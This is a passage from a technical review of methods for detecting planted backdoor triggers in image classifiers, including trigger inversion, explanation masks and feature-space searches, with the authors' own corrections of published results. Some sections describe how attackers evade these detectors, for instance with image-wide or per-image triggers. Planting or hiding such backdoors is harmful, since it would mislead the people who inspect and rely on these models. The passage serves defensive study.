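The argument depends on the choice of $p(x)$. Fong and Vedaldi want to describe a network under normal operating conditions, so they exclude artifacts, which almost never occur there. They accept that artifacts are informative about part of the network's behaviour. An inspector is interested in that part, because a planted trigger is also an input that normal operation almost never produces. In the five-pixel model, for example, the deletion mask with a white fill incorrectly explains why the network classifies a clean image as an A, but it reveals the backdoor.

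So the trigger's rule is global in that it covers images of every class, but only after someone has stamped the trigger on them. Clean test images don't contain the trigger, so the rule predicts none of the model's answers on the test set, whereas an ordinary global explanation should predict many of them. Some natural triggers come closer to this standard, such as the grass that helps a model recognize real photographs of cows.

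A trigger also shows what could drive the model's prediction, without showing what drove it on a particular image. In the five-pixel model, the prediction for every clean B image depends only on pixels 3 and 4. Taking the recovered trigger as an explanation of class B would wrongly suggest that the model recognizes these images by pixel 5.

An image that carries a planted trigger may not contain the recovered one. In the two Trojan Attack models that Wang and colleagues tested, the recovered triggers appeared in a different part of the image from the planted ones, although both made the model predict the same class. To find what drove a particular prediction, an explainer has to edit that image and check whether the prediction changes, as a deletion mask does.

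A trigger is therefore a global explanation only of how the model responds to one intervention. An inspector does not need it to be a global explanation of how the model classifies ordinary images.

### Researchers who make the connection

Guo and colleagues build an explanation mask directly into TABOR. They had noticed that a recovered trigger often covers the planted one but includes extra pixels. One remedy would be to stamp the recovered trigger on clean images, compute an explanation of the target label for each, and keep the pixels that most of the explanations share. To save computation, they instead set the explanation's keep mask equal to the trigger's mask. For masks made only of zeros and ones, this removes everything except the trigger, and the extra term becomes

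$$\lambda_6\;\ell\big(t,\, f(m\cdot\Delta)\big)$$

One term requires the trigger to produce the target class by itself on a black background, which is a preservation test. Another term, which resembles a deletion test, blacks out the trigger's location in a clean image and requires the model to still recognize the true class. This penalizes triggers that work by covering the traffic sign.

The derivation has two gaps. Guo and colleagues describe the result of the explanation formula as a minimal set of features, but the formula has no size penalty, so TABOR must add a separate one to keep the mask small. The simplification also fails for the intermediate mask values that gradient descent uses. At a mask value of 0.5, a quarter of the original pixel's value would remain.

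With the added terms, TABOR's masks matched the planted triggers better than Neural Cleanse's did in 18 of 20 backdoored traffic-sign models, as measured by a score that combines precision and recall. But the comparison tested all the new terms together, so it doesn't show how much the explanation term contributed.

Zhao and colleagues' search produced both class explanations and triggers. Their class patterns work as triggers on ordinary networks, and they conclude that such networks may have backdoors too (called natural triggers here). On backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, patterns covering just 1 percent of the image resembled the planted trigger and were highly effective. Patterns of that size had almost no effect on ordinary networks.

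However, they object to using learned fills to explain a class. In their view, such a search drifts towards regions where the network has learned little and is easy to fool, so a canvas should not itself come from an optimization. This is a reasonable objection to treating Neural Cleanse's trigger for a clean class as an explanation. It applies much less to a planted trigger, which the network learned from thousands of poisoned images. Wang and colleagues hope their method will limit the risks of opaque models while interpretability remains out of reach, and they don't present it as an explanation.

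### Huang and colleagues' comparison

The most direct comparison comes from Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, looks for the smallest part of an image that leaves the model's output unchanged. With a keep mask $k$, it solves

$$\min_{k}\;\; \big\|f(x) - f\big(k\cdot x + (1-k)\cdot\delta\big)\big\|_1 + \alpha\,\|k\|_1 + \beta\,\text{TV}(k)$$

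$f$ returns either the class scores before conversion to probabilities or the activations of a late layer. The fill $\delta$ is a single random colour, redrawn at every step. With a black fill, the mask for a black-and-white trigger marked only the white pixels.

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues compare Cognitive Distillation's objective with those of Neural Cleanse, meaningful perturbation (Fong and Vedaldi's method) and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image. They conclude that meaningful perturbation is closer to Neural Cleanse than to Cognitive Distillation, because meaningful perturbation and Neural Cleanse both use cross-entropy with a class label.

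That reason doesn't match the original paper. The appendix gives meaningful perturbation a cross-entropy term towards a class $y_t$, and minimizing that term raises the probability of the class. Minimizing Fong and Vedaldi's deletion objective, which contains no cross-entropy, lowers the probability of the class being explained. The appendix also describes the method in two inconsistent ways, as a search that maximizes a class score and as the removal of whatever makes a cat image look like a cat. Only the second matches the deletion objective.

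The error would affect anyone who implemented the formula as printed. Suppose $y_t$ is the model's current answer, B, for the triggered image (1, 1, 0, 0, 1). The probability of B is 0.73 if the scores are converted in the usual way. Blacking out pixels 1 and 2 raises it to 0.95, so with a small enough size penalty the search would mark those pixels, which are evidence *against* B, rather than the trigger. If $y_t$ is another class, the formula gives a counterfactual explanation.

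A corrected comparison separates the two versions of meaningful perturbation:

| Method | Aim | Size penalty falls on |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reach a chosen class | The replaced region |
| Meaningful perturbation, deletion | Leave the current class | The replaced region |
| Meaningful perturbation, preservation | Keep the current class | The kept region |
| Cognitive Distillation | Keep the whole output | The kept region |

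Huang and colleagues' conclusion holds for the deletion mask, but not for the reason they give. The deletion mask and Neural Cleanse both search for a small change that alters the classifier's output, whereas Cognitive Distillation searches for a small part of the input that preserves it. The conclusion is wrong for the preservation mask, which is the most similar to Cognitive Distillation and is missing from the appendix.

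Cognitive Distillation still differs from a preservation mask because it optimizes the mask to reproduce every output, not only the score of one class. On the triggered five-pixel image with a black fill, a preservation mask for B keeps only pixel 5. Cognitive Distillation, applied to the class scores with a small size penalty, would also keep pixels 1 and 2, because they give A its score of 2. Its mask can shrink to the trigger only if the trigger also largely determines the scores of the other classes.

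## Detecting backdoors with explanation masks

An explanation can highlight a trigger only if the image contains one. Some defenders may have such images without knowing which ones they are, for example in a camera feed or a training set collected from the internet. They can compute an explanation for every image and look for anomalies. A defender who has only the model and clean images must instead look in the explanations for signs of a trigger that none of the images contains.

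### Moving the suspicious region to other images

*SentiNet* (2018) introduced a detector for attacks that stay within one part of an image and work on many images, as a sticker does. It checks each incoming image in three steps:

1. Use a Grad-CAM heatmap to find the region that contributed most to the prediction.
2. Cut out this region and paste it onto a set of clean images.
3. Count how many of them the model now assigns to the class it predicted for the suspicious image.

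A trigger pasted onto clean images should change the model's label for nearly all of them. A large piece of an ordinary object can also change many labels, partly because it covers part of the image. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with the region's content replaced by a meaningless pattern, such as noise. If the model's confidence stays high with the noise but its label changes with the original content, covering part of the image cannot explain the change.

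The heatmap only supplies a candidate trigger, and the pasting test detects the backdoor. The count in step 3 is in effect the candidate's attack success rate, which trigger inversion raises by optimization. SentiNet takes its candidate from an image, so it needs no search, but it can work only after someone has used the trigger. The trigger must also fit into one region and work on other images. Huang and colleagues, who developed Cognitive Distillation, note that newer attacks can evade methods such as SentiNet, citing two that give each image its own trigger.

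On average, SentiNet caught 96.22 percent of attacked images and accepted 95.36 percent of clean ones. A detector with these rates is less useful when attacks are rare. If 10 images in a stream of 10,000 carry a trigger, it will probably catch nine or ten of them, but will also flag about 464 clean images.

### Mask size as the test

Cognitive Distillation uses the size of an explanation mask as the detection score. For each image, it searches for the smallest smooth mask that leaves the model's output unchanged. It flags the image if the mask is unusually small:

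$$\|k\|_1 \leq t, \qquad t = \mu - \gamma\sigma$$

Here $k$ is the keep mask, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of mask sizes on images known to be clean. $\gamma$ sets how strict the test is. Huang and colleagues used $\gamma = 1$ when they needed a fixed threshold. If mask sizes follow a normal distribution, this value flags about 16 percent of clean images, so a defender who must act on every flag would want a larger one. A defender with a poisoned training set may have no images known to be clean, but can still sort the set by mask size and examine the images with the smallest masks.

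Neural Cleanse compares the classes of one model with each other, so it fails when the model has only two. Cognitive Distillation compares images, so the number of classes doesn't limit it.

The mask sizes are meaningful only if removing a pixel always changes the image, so Cognitive Distillation fills removed pixels with a new random colour at every step. With a black fill, the masks left out dark parts of horses and peacocks in clean photographs as well as the black parts of triggers. A fixed grey fill would cause the same problem for grey pixels.

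Each mask takes 100 optimization steps, so computing masks for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 requires running an image through the network 5 million times, as many as in 100 epochs of training. Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for 60 epochs, so screening the training set takes more computation than training the model.

### Results on twelve attacks

Huang and colleagues' main experiment covered 12 attacks, 6 network architectures and 3 datasets, though not every combination, with triggers in 5 percent of the training images. They ran eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs, with five architectures per attack, and two attacks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with two architectures per attack. This gives 64 backdoored models, 55 of them trained on CIFAR-10.

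Averaged over attacks and datasets, the version of Cognitive Distillation that preserves the class scores had an AUROC of 0.9645 on training images and 0.9490 on test images. A version that preserves the activations of a late layer had AUROCs of 0.9266 and 0.9174.

None of the five other detectors averaged more than 0.85. The table compares Cognitive Distillation with two of them, STRIP and the frequency detector, on CIFAR-10 training images. STRIP blends an image with others and flags it if the prediction hardly changes. The frequency detector breaks an image down into fine and coarse patterns and uses a trained classifier to recognize the traces that triggers leave in them.

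| Trigger | Cognitive Distillation | STRIP | Frequency detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.9403 | 0.9789 | 0.9232 |
| Periodic signal over the image (SIG) | 0.9691 | 0.8168 | 0.6295 |
| Smooth pattern over the image (Smooth) | 0.9109 | 0.5852 | 0.5132 |
| Photo filter (Nashville) | 0.9810 | 0.5162 | 0.7053 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.9569 | 0.8498 | 0.9631 |
| Average over all eleven attacks | 0.9555 | 0.7980 | 0.8462 |

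Cognitive Distillation's advantage is its consistency. On the CIFAR-10 training images, at least one rival method did better on five of the eleven attacks, but by less than 0.01 on four of them. The larger gap was on the small-patch attack, although one might expect that kind of trigger to give the clearest mask. On test images, Cognitive Distillation's worst result was 0.8531, on an attack that adds its trigger without changing the images' labels. STRIP scored 0.9604 on the same attack.

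The averages also hide large differences between architectures. With the small patch, the AUROC was 1.0000 on ResNet-18 and 0.7410 on a much deeper related network with 101 layers. Huang and colleagues don't report a cause. One possible cause is an untuned size penalty, because the same penalty weight can have a different effect on networks whose class scores are on different scales.

A high AUROC can still come with many false alarms, because only one training image in twenty is poisoned. For the warping attack on ResNet-18, the AUROC was 0.9571, but the average precision was 0.37. Average precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned, averaged over a range of thresholds. Across all 64 models, average precision was 0.77 for Cognitive Distillation and 0.52 for the best of the other methods compared.

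### Small masks for large triggers

Huang and colleagues examined the masks for eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. Three attacks use patches or a few scattered pixels, and their masks showed the triggers. This suggests that the trigger largely determined the scores of all classes, because the mask has to preserve all of those scores. The other eight attacks alter the entire image, but their masks were also small and consisted of scattered pixels away from the main object, whereas the mask for a clean image followed the object.

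The team's explanation is that the link between a trigger and its target class is much simpler than the link between, say, a horse's appearance and the label "horse". A network can learn the simpler link from only part of the trigger.

To test this, the researchers kept each trigger only where its mask was above 0.05, restored the original pixels elsewhere, and trained new models on the result. For the eight large triggers, this reduced the altered area from the whole image to about 40 percent of it. When they tested the new models with the full triggers, attack success rates stayed close to their earlier values and rose slightly for three attacks. Part of a trigger is therefore enough to teach a network the backdoor. The experiment is weaker evidence about the original models, which learned from the full triggers.

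The 40 percent also shows that "small" here means that a mask has a low sum. Many values in these masks are low but not zero, so the masks resemble the diffuse ones that trigger inversion sometimes produces. Someone who expects a compact shape might not recognize them as a trigger.

### Attackers who know about the test

An attacker who knows that small masks arouse suspicion can try to make the masks larger. Huang and colleagues tried bigger and more visible triggers, fainter triggers, and a training procedure that pushes the network to respond evenly to all pixels of a triggered image. Bigger triggers evaded detection only when they were about as large as the main object. Very faint triggers also evaded detection, but the attacks then barely worked.

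The modified training produced larger masks for photo filters and similar triggers, but it reduced the success rates of those attacks to 40 percent or less. For patches and three other kinds of attack, detection kept an AUROC above 0.8, which Huang and colleagues count as a success, but the AUROC was above 0.998 on the same architecture with normal training. The backdoor with the small patch still worked every time, so an attacker might be able to make it somewhat harder to detect without making it less effective.

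### Finding biases with the same masks

Huang and colleagues also applied Cognitive Distillation to CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for 40 attributes such as hair colour, beard and makeup. Nobody had planted a trigger. They trained a classifier for each attribute and selected the 0.5 percent of images with the smallest masks, on the assumption that the classifier had found these unusually easy. They then checked which other attributes were overrepresented among them:

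$$s(j,i) = \frac{P_{ij} - P_j}{\max(P_j,\, 1-P_j)}$$

$P_j$ is the share of all images that have attribute $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the same share among the images selected for classifier $i$. If 15 percent of all portraits showed blond hair but 90 percent of the selected ones did, the score would be 0.75/0.85, or 0.88.

For the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup had the highest scores, which matches a bias other researchers had already found in CelebA. Brown and black hair had negative scores. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that gender is hard to predict for people with these hair colours. A simpler reading is that the more blond people a selection contains, the fewer people with other hair colours it can include. Negative scores are also hard to compare because the lowest possible score depends on how common an attribute is. For example, an attribute that 20 percent of portraits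 have can't score below −0.25.

The study uses the same mask to explain predictions and to detect backdoors. The mask shows which part of a portrait was enough for the prediction, and a small mask means that the prediction rests on very little of the image. Either a planted trigger or a shortcut that the model learned from ordinary data can produce a small mask, so Huang and colleagues recommend examining images with small masks even when nobody suspects an attack.

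### Explaining classes the model did not predict

Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) object in *NeuronInspect* that SentiNet needs a triggered image, which may not be available until the attack has happened. (They are a separate team from the one behind Cognitive Distillation.) Their detector needs only clean images. For each class, including those the model did not predict, it computes the gradient of the class's score with respect to the pixels. The result is a heatmap of the pixels that would raise the score most if they changed.

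In the earlier five-pixel model, a gradient heatmap can reveal a trigger that is absent from the image. On clean images, a deletion mask with a black fill missed the trigger, pixel 5. But the score for the backdoored class B is $x_3 + x_4 + 3x_5$, so its gradient is (0, 0, 1, 1, 3) for any image, and the heatmap is brightest at pixel 5.

Real networks are not linear, and their heatmaps change from image to image. NeuronInspect relies on three features that should all be low for a backdoored class:

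- **Sparseness** is the sum of the heatmap's values, which should be low if only the trigger's location lights up.
- **Smoothness** measures abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which should be few if the bright area is compact.
- **Persistence** measures how much the bright areas differ between images. They should hardly differ, because the trigger is always in the same place.

A weighted sum of the three heatmap features replaces mask size in the outlier test of Neural Cleanse. The method uses only evidence from the heatmaps, and it detects a backdoor by comparing this sum across classes.

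The sum of a heatmap depends on its overall strength as well as its concentration. In the five-pixel model, the sum is 5 for class B and 2 for class A, so B wrongly looks less suspicious. Scaling each map to a maximum of 1 gives 1.67 for B and 2 for A, which is the intended order. The printed formula for persistence combines all the maps with an exclusive-or, which counts a pixel if an odd number of maps mark it. This measures disagreement between two maps, but with five maps it counts a pixel that is bright in all of them as a difference and leaves out one that is bright in only two.

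Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava tested 20 backdoored traffic-sign models, covering two trigger patterns, two corner positions and patch sizes from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels. NeuronInspect flagged only the true target in all 20 models, and Neural Cleanse did so in 11. In two others, Neural Cleanse flagged the target and another class, in two it flagged only wrong classes, and in five it flagged nothing. The seven models in which it missed the target all had patches of 12 by 12 pixels or larger, the largest of which cover 19 percent of the image. NeuronInspect was about ten times as fast, taking 54 seconds per model instead of 557, because it needs no optimization.

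There is much less evidence about false alarms. The tests included one clean traffic-sign model, with an index of 1.34, and one clean digit model, whose index of 1.77 was not far below the cutoff of 2. The result also depends on combining the three features, and their weights differ between the two datasets. For one backdoored traffic-sign model, neither sparseness nor smoothness alone flagged any class, while persistence alone flagged the target class and wrongly flagged two others. Without backdoored examples to test on, an inspector would have no obvious way to choose the weights for a new kind of model.

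### Drawing what a class looks like to the model

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, also start from the problem that ordinary explanations apply to one image. They compute an "input-agnostic" saliency map for a whole class. The search builds a single pattern the size of an image. At each step it subtracts the current pattern from a batch of 128 images, calculates which change would make the model more likely to assign them to the class, and updates the pattern. A limit on the pattern's overall magnitude stops a few pixels from dominating, and a later stage removes parts to which the network's filters barely respond.

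The search has more in common with trigger inversion than with a mask explanation, although its result is called a saliency map. Like trigger inversion, it works towards a chosen class, uses many images and learns its own pattern. The main difference from trigger inversion is that it has no mask, so nothing pushes the pattern to cover a small area.

For ordinary classes on VGG-16, the maps showed shapes people could relate to the class. Akhtar and Jalwana then trained three VGG-16 models with backdoors. In one, a Nike logo made the model classify any image as a castle. The maps for the target classes contained recognizable traces of the triggers.

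This is a demonstration and not yet a detector, because people judged the maps by eye, there was no rule for flagging a class, and the researchers knew which logo to look for. One map for VGG-16 took about 19 minutes on a modern graphics card, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 13 days. Once another method has flagged a class, the maps could be more useful for showing what the trigger might look like.

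### Exciting the neurons that an explanation selects

SRI International, one of the TrojAI teams, applied explanations to neurons instead of pixels. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) assume that a backdoor depends on a few neurons, and that these neurons also contribute somewhat to the target class on clean images. They support the first assumption with a mathematical argument that training a trigger to survive small changes concentrates its effect on a few features.

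For each class, the detector uses clean images to rank the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer by how much they contribute to that class's score. It then sets the top neurons, a few at a time, to twice the highest activation in the layer and records how fast the model's accuracy on clean images falls. In a backdoored model, changing a handful of neurons should be enough to send most images to the target class.

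The five-pixel model behaves this way if we treat its pixels as neurons. The highest activation is 1, so the detector sets the selected pixels to 2. Doing this to pixel 5, the top pixel for class B, changes the scores of a clean A image from 2–0 in favour of A to 6–2 in favour of B. Doing it to pixel 1, one of the two top pixels for A, only brings a clean B image to a 2–2 tie.

A second network uses the accuracy curves for all classes to classify the model as clean or backdoored. It is trained on hundreds of models whose status is known. The explanation is used only to choose which neurons to disturb. The table gives AUROC values on models that were not used to train this network. The SRI figures are for the version that ranks neurons with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients on a path from a blank input to the real one.

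| Models | SRI's detector | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

In round 1, where the models had five classes, Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing. Sikka and colleagues suggest that its outlier test works better with more classes, which is consistent with the anomaly index being weak in small models. But trigger inversion can perform much better with a stronger implementation, such as Purdue's, which scored above 0.9 in rounds 2 and 3.

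SRI's detector did worse after round 1 because some triggers worked only on images from one or two classes. In round 2, it scored 0.95 on triggers that worked on all classes, 0.63 on those that worked on two, and 0.55 on those that worked on one. A trigger for a single class may need to move only a few images to the target class, so the neurons behind it contribute little to the target's score on the rest. The detector also did better on polygon patches (0.83) than on photo filters (0.65).

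Reese and colleagues put SRI's work on attention and attribution patterns in the trigger inversion chapter of the programme's final report. SRI's TopoTrigger also uses a network trained on known models, but that network takes features of recovered triggers as input.

### TABOR's explanation inside the trigger search

TABOR uses an explanation while searching for the trigger. Guo and colleagues first ran a plain trigger search on one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign model and found four kinds of problem in the recovered triggers.

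They added a penalty for each problem:

| Problem | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Too large | The size of the mask, and of the pattern outside it |
| Scattered | Squared differences between neighbouring values |
| Blocks the object | Failure to recognize the true class once the trigger's area is black |
| Includes irrelevant pixels | Failure to produce the target class from the trigger alone |

The last penalty is the simplified explanation term described earlier. Pattern values outside the mask don't reach the image, but they would if the mask grew to include them. The penalty on these values stops them from drifting to arbitrary colours.

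TABOR has six penalty weights where Neural Cleanse has one. It adjusts them in a similar way, starting low and raising all of them while the trigger still works. In a test on one traffic-sign model, changing the weights' starting values made almost no difference to detection.

The penalties also reflect assumptions about the attacker. Guo and colleagues consider only simple shapes and symbols in the corner of an image, because a trigger in the middle is more likely to hide something important. The sticker on a stop sign in BadNets would fall outside this scope.

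After the search, TABOR rates each class's trigger with a quality measure, and a low value is suspicious:

$$A = \log\frac{\text{area}}{d^2} + \log\frac{\text{roughness}}{d(d-1)} - \log p_{\text{attack}} - \log p_{\text{crop}} - \log p_{\text{explain}}$$

Here $d$ is the image's width in pixels, the area is the number of pixels in the trigger, and the roughness is the number of neighbouring pixel pairs with only one pixel in the trigger. The three probabilities are the trigger's success rate, the model's accuracy with the trigger cropped out, and its success when given only the parts of the stamped image that an explanation marks as important. The measure then goes through the same outlier test that Neural Cleanse applies to mask size.

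Shape and size dominate the measure $A$ unless the explanation fails almost completely. For example, on a 32 by 32 image, a solid 8 by 8 pixel square in the corner has an area of 64 and a roughness of 16. Spreading the 64 pixels out so that none touch each other or the edge raises the roughness to 256, which adds $\log 16$, or 2.77, to $A$. Reducing the explanation's success from 100 to 50 percent adds only 0.69. In TABOR, the explanation shapes the search and supplies one of five features, but it is not what detects the backdoor.

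### How much better TABOR is

Guo and colleagues tested TABOR on 20 backdoored traffic-sign models and 20 backdoored models for 50 ImageNet classes, with squares and Firefox logos of various sizes as triggers. They report that TABOR reliably found the planted backdoors and flagged no clean models, while Neural Cleanse often failed. Within backdoored models, TABOR typically also flagged some classes that the attacker had not targeted. The researchers consider this harmless because repairing a model against extra triggers does not reduce its accuracy, but these false alarms would still mislead an inspector who wants to know which class the attacker chose.

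TABOR also recovered the ImageNet triggers more faithfully than Neural Cleanse, scoring higher on a combined measure of precision and recall in 19 of the 20 models. This count corrects one printed score for Neural Cleanse, 0.616, which should be about 0.06 according to the precision and recall beside it. In three models, the trigger from Neural Cleanse did not overlap the planted one.

On ImageNet, most of TABOR's masks lay largely within the Firefox logo used as the trigger, but none covered more than 27 percent of it. This fits the finding from Cognitive Distillation that a network may learn only part of a trigger. If so, a search cannot recover the rest, however good its penalties are.

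TABOR's advantage over Neural Cleanse is less certain in detection than in recovery. On deeper networks, and on a face model with a backdoor from Trojan Attack, both methods identified the right class without false flags. On small traffic-sign models, the Neural Cleanse results in the TABOR paper conflict with those in the NeuronInspect paper. In the first, Guo and colleagues write that Neural Cleanse "almost completely fails" when the trigger's size, shape and location vary. In the second, Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava varied the same properties on the same dataset, and Neural Cleanse flagged the true target in all 12 models with patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels.

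The two teams trained their own models, used different target classes, and each ran its own Neural Cleanse baseline. The size of TABOR's lead over Neural Cleanse may therefore depend on how well each team set up the baseline. Search setup also made a large difference between the teams in TrojAI.

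## Triggers that are not small patches

Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and TABOR represent a trigger as one mask and one pattern that stay the same for every image, and they assume the mask is small. This suits a sticker, but attackers also use other kinds of trigger. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) sorts triggers into four kinds by where the change takes place. Patches and blended pictures change the pixels directly, photo filters change the image signal, and warping changes more abstract features. The fourth kind changes the numbers that represent the colours, for instance by allowing fewer colour levels.

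### What the mask search makes of them

A blended trigger mixes a faint picture into the whole image. The stamping formula can express this exactly by using the same low mask value everywhere, but the resulting mask isn't small. *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) blended a Hello Kitty picture into images of 32 by 32 pixels at a strength of 0.15. The mask for this trigger has a size of 0.15 × 1,024, or about 154, compared with 16 for the white square on the traffic signs. In the NeuronInspect tests, Neural Cleanse began to miss target classes at roughly the larger of these sizes.

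A colour filter computes each new pixel value from the old one. For example, the filter $x' = 0.7x + 0.2$ reduces contrast and brightens the shadows. The stamping formula multiplies the old pixel by $1-m$, so it can reproduce this filter with a mask value of 0.3 and a pattern value of 0.67 at every pixel. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this mask's size is about 15,000. A filter that increases contrast, such as $x' = 1.2x - 0.1$, would need a mask value of −0.2, which is outside the range the search uses. One mask value also can't reproduce a filter that changes the contrast of red and blue by different amounts, because all colour channels share the mask.

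Warping shifts parts of the image by small distances, so its effect on a pixel depends on the neighbouring pixels. Shifting a row of four pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 one place to the right changes the third pixel from 1 to 0. The same shift applied to 1, 1, 0, 0 changes the third pixel from 0 to 1. A single fixed pattern can't reproduce both changes, because it would have to be black at that pixel for the first image and white for the second.

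Some attacks use a generative network to make a different pattern for each image. These attacks plant no shared pattern, so a search for one mask and one pattern has no small solution to recover.

The search still returns a working trigger for each of these attacks. Cheng and colleagues argue that the inputs that activate a backdoor can occupy a small, isolated region of image space, in which case a search that starts from clean images follows the gradients towards the much larger region of ordinary members of the target class. In a network with a warping backdoor, Neural Cleanse returned a trigger so large that it resembled natural features of the target class, and its size was not suspicious.

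In one set of tests, Neural Cleanse correctly classified models as clean or backdoored 55 percent of the time for one photo filter, 45 percent for another and 65 percent for warping, where guessing would give 50 percent. Cognitive Distillation found small masks on image-wide triggers, but it started from images that contained the triggers. Attackers can also train models in ways that make trigger inversion harder.

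### Searching in the model's features

An inspector who has only the model and clean images can apply the mask to the network's internal activations instead of the input pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) describe one version of this, FeatureRE, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They examined six networks, each backdoored with a different attack, and found that most triggered images produced similar values in the neurons most responsible for the backdoor, whatever else the images showed. This was true even though the triggers in some of the attacks differed from image to image.

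Let $g(x)$ be the features in the last convolutional layer and $h$ the rest of the network. FeatureRE applies the stamping formula to the features:

$$\min_{F,\,m}\;\; \ell\Big(t,\; h\big((1-m)\cdot g(x) + m\cdot p\big)\Big), \qquad p = \text{mean of } m\cdot g(F(x)) \text{ over the clean images}$$

In FeatureRE, $F$ is a second neural network that turns clean images into triggered ones, and $p$ is the average feature pattern of the triggered images. The mask $m$ now selects neurons. Three constraints keep the solution plausible: $F$ may change an image only slightly, the selected neurons must have nearly the same values for all triggered images, and the mask may cover no more than about 5 percent of the features. FeatureRE flags the model if putting $p$ into the features of clean images sends more than 80 percent of them to the candidate class. It doesn't compare classes with each other,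 so it avoids the anomaly index's problem with two-class models.

Wang, Mei and colleagues tested it on 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models per attack and 20 clean models, using ten clean images per class. ABS is an older scanner that adds a term to the search to excite suspected backdoor neurons. Each cell gives the number of backdoored models flagged, then the number of clean models flagged.

| Trigger | TABOR | K-Arm | ABS | FeatureRE |
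|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20, 3 | 20, 0 | 18, 0 | 20, 1 |
| Photo filter | 5, 3 | 0, 0 | 13, 0 | 18, 1 |
| Warping | 3, 3 | 9, 0 | 11, 0 | 18, 1 |
| Different pattern for each image | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 19, 1 |

K-Arm is still the better choice for patches, where it made no errors. For warping, TABOR flagged as many clean models as backdoored ones, so its results didn't help tell them apart.

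FeatureRE depends on limiting how much $F$ can change the image, because a network this flexible can otherwise learn to fool a clean model. When the limit was raised from 0.15 to 0.35, the number of clean models falsely flagged rose from 1 to 3 out of 20.

The drawback is that the mask now marks positions in a layer rather than a region of the image, and Wang, Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the layer's values have no natural physical meaning. The inspector can run $F$ on a photograph and compare the result with the original, but the change may be spread faintly over the whole picture, and the comparison does not show which part of the change matters.

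### Learning a space in which the trigger is small

UNICORN keeps the idea of a small mask but also learns the space in which to apply it. A faint wave pattern, for example, changes almost every pixel. If the image is written as a sum of waves, however, the same trigger changes the strength of only one of them. The inspector doesn't know which description suits the planted trigger, so UNICORN trains one network, $P$, to convert the image and another, $Q$, to convert it back:

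$$x' = Q\big((1-m)\cdot P(x) + m\cdot\Delta\big)$$

If $P$ and $Q$ leave the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. The search is again for a change that produces the target class. $Q$ must undo $P$ on clean images, the mask must stay small, and the stamped image must look similar to the original.

Many general transformations that have nothing to do with a backdoor would still meet these conditions. UNICORN therefore also combines the internal features that the trigger controls with the remaining features of other, randomly chosen images, and requires the model to still predict the target class.

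Across eight attacks and nine models, the recovered triggers had an average success rate of 95.60 percent. This shows that UNICORN can find working triggers of many kinds, but it doesn't measure how well UNICORN tells backdoored models from clean ones. Li, Wang and colleagues also object to the amount of computation needed to train two networks for each candidate class. If the trigger works on only one source class, a ten-class model has 90 pairs of source and target classes to check and may need 180 networks. The recovered mask is small, but it lies in a space that $P$ has learned, so the inspector can again look only at the images before and after the change.

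Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start from the features the model needs for its normal work. Their method, BTI-DBF, first separates these from the rest. In the notation used above, with $y$ as the true class of a clean image, *BAN* (2024) gives this step as

$$\min_{m}\;\; \ell\big(y,\, h(m\cdot g(x))\big) - \ell\big(y,\, h((1-m)\cdot g(x))\big)$$

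BTI-DBF first selects the normal features, which should be enough to classify the image correctly, while the remaining features should not be enough. MaRC combines preservation and deletion in the same way to explain a prediction, but it selects pixels instead of neurons. This step doesn't have to be repeated for each class, because its formula contains no candidate target class. BTI-DBF then looks for a change to the image that leaves the normal features alone and alters the others as much as possible.

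*BAN* points out that the formula has no penalty on the size of the mask. Selecting more features makes the first term smaller and the second loss larger, and both changes lower the total. The mask can therefore become all ones, leaving no features to attribute to a backdoor. *BAN* replaces this step with its own version and reports that this solves the problem.

Even a good separation may not reproduce the trigger. *REFINE* (2025) tested BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10. The method recovered a patch well, but when the trigger was a blended picture, the recovered pattern differed greatly from the planted one. A pattern recovered this way is therefore not a reliable guide to what the attacker's trigger looks like.

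### A separate change for each image

CEPA, the method of Li, Wang and colleagues, needs no additional networks. It gives each clean image its own small change $\delta_x$ and requires only that all the changes have a similar effect inside the model:

$$\min_{\delta_x,\,\mu}\;\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big(-\log f_t(x+\delta_x) + \lambda\,\big\|g(x+\delta_x) - g(x) - \mu\big\|^2\Big)$$

Here $g$ can be any internal layer, and $\mu$ is the common effect, which the program sets to the average after each step. The changes $\delta_x$ start at zero, and the search stops when they are no longer shrinking and at least 90 percent of the images are still classified as the target class. Without the second term, each $\delta_x$ would be an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

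CEPA measures the length of the average feature shift and the ratio of the shifts' spread to that length. Suppose that, for a backdoored class, the changes to two images shift a layer's two features by (5, 1) and (5, −1). The average shift is (5, 0), with length 5, and each shift is 1 away from it, so the ratio is 0.2. For a clean class, suppose the shifts are (1, 5) and (5, −1), which are as long as the first two but point in different directions. Their average is (3, 2), with length 3.6, and each shift is also 3.6 away from it, so the ratio is 1. A backdoored class should have an unusually long average shift and an unusually low ratio.

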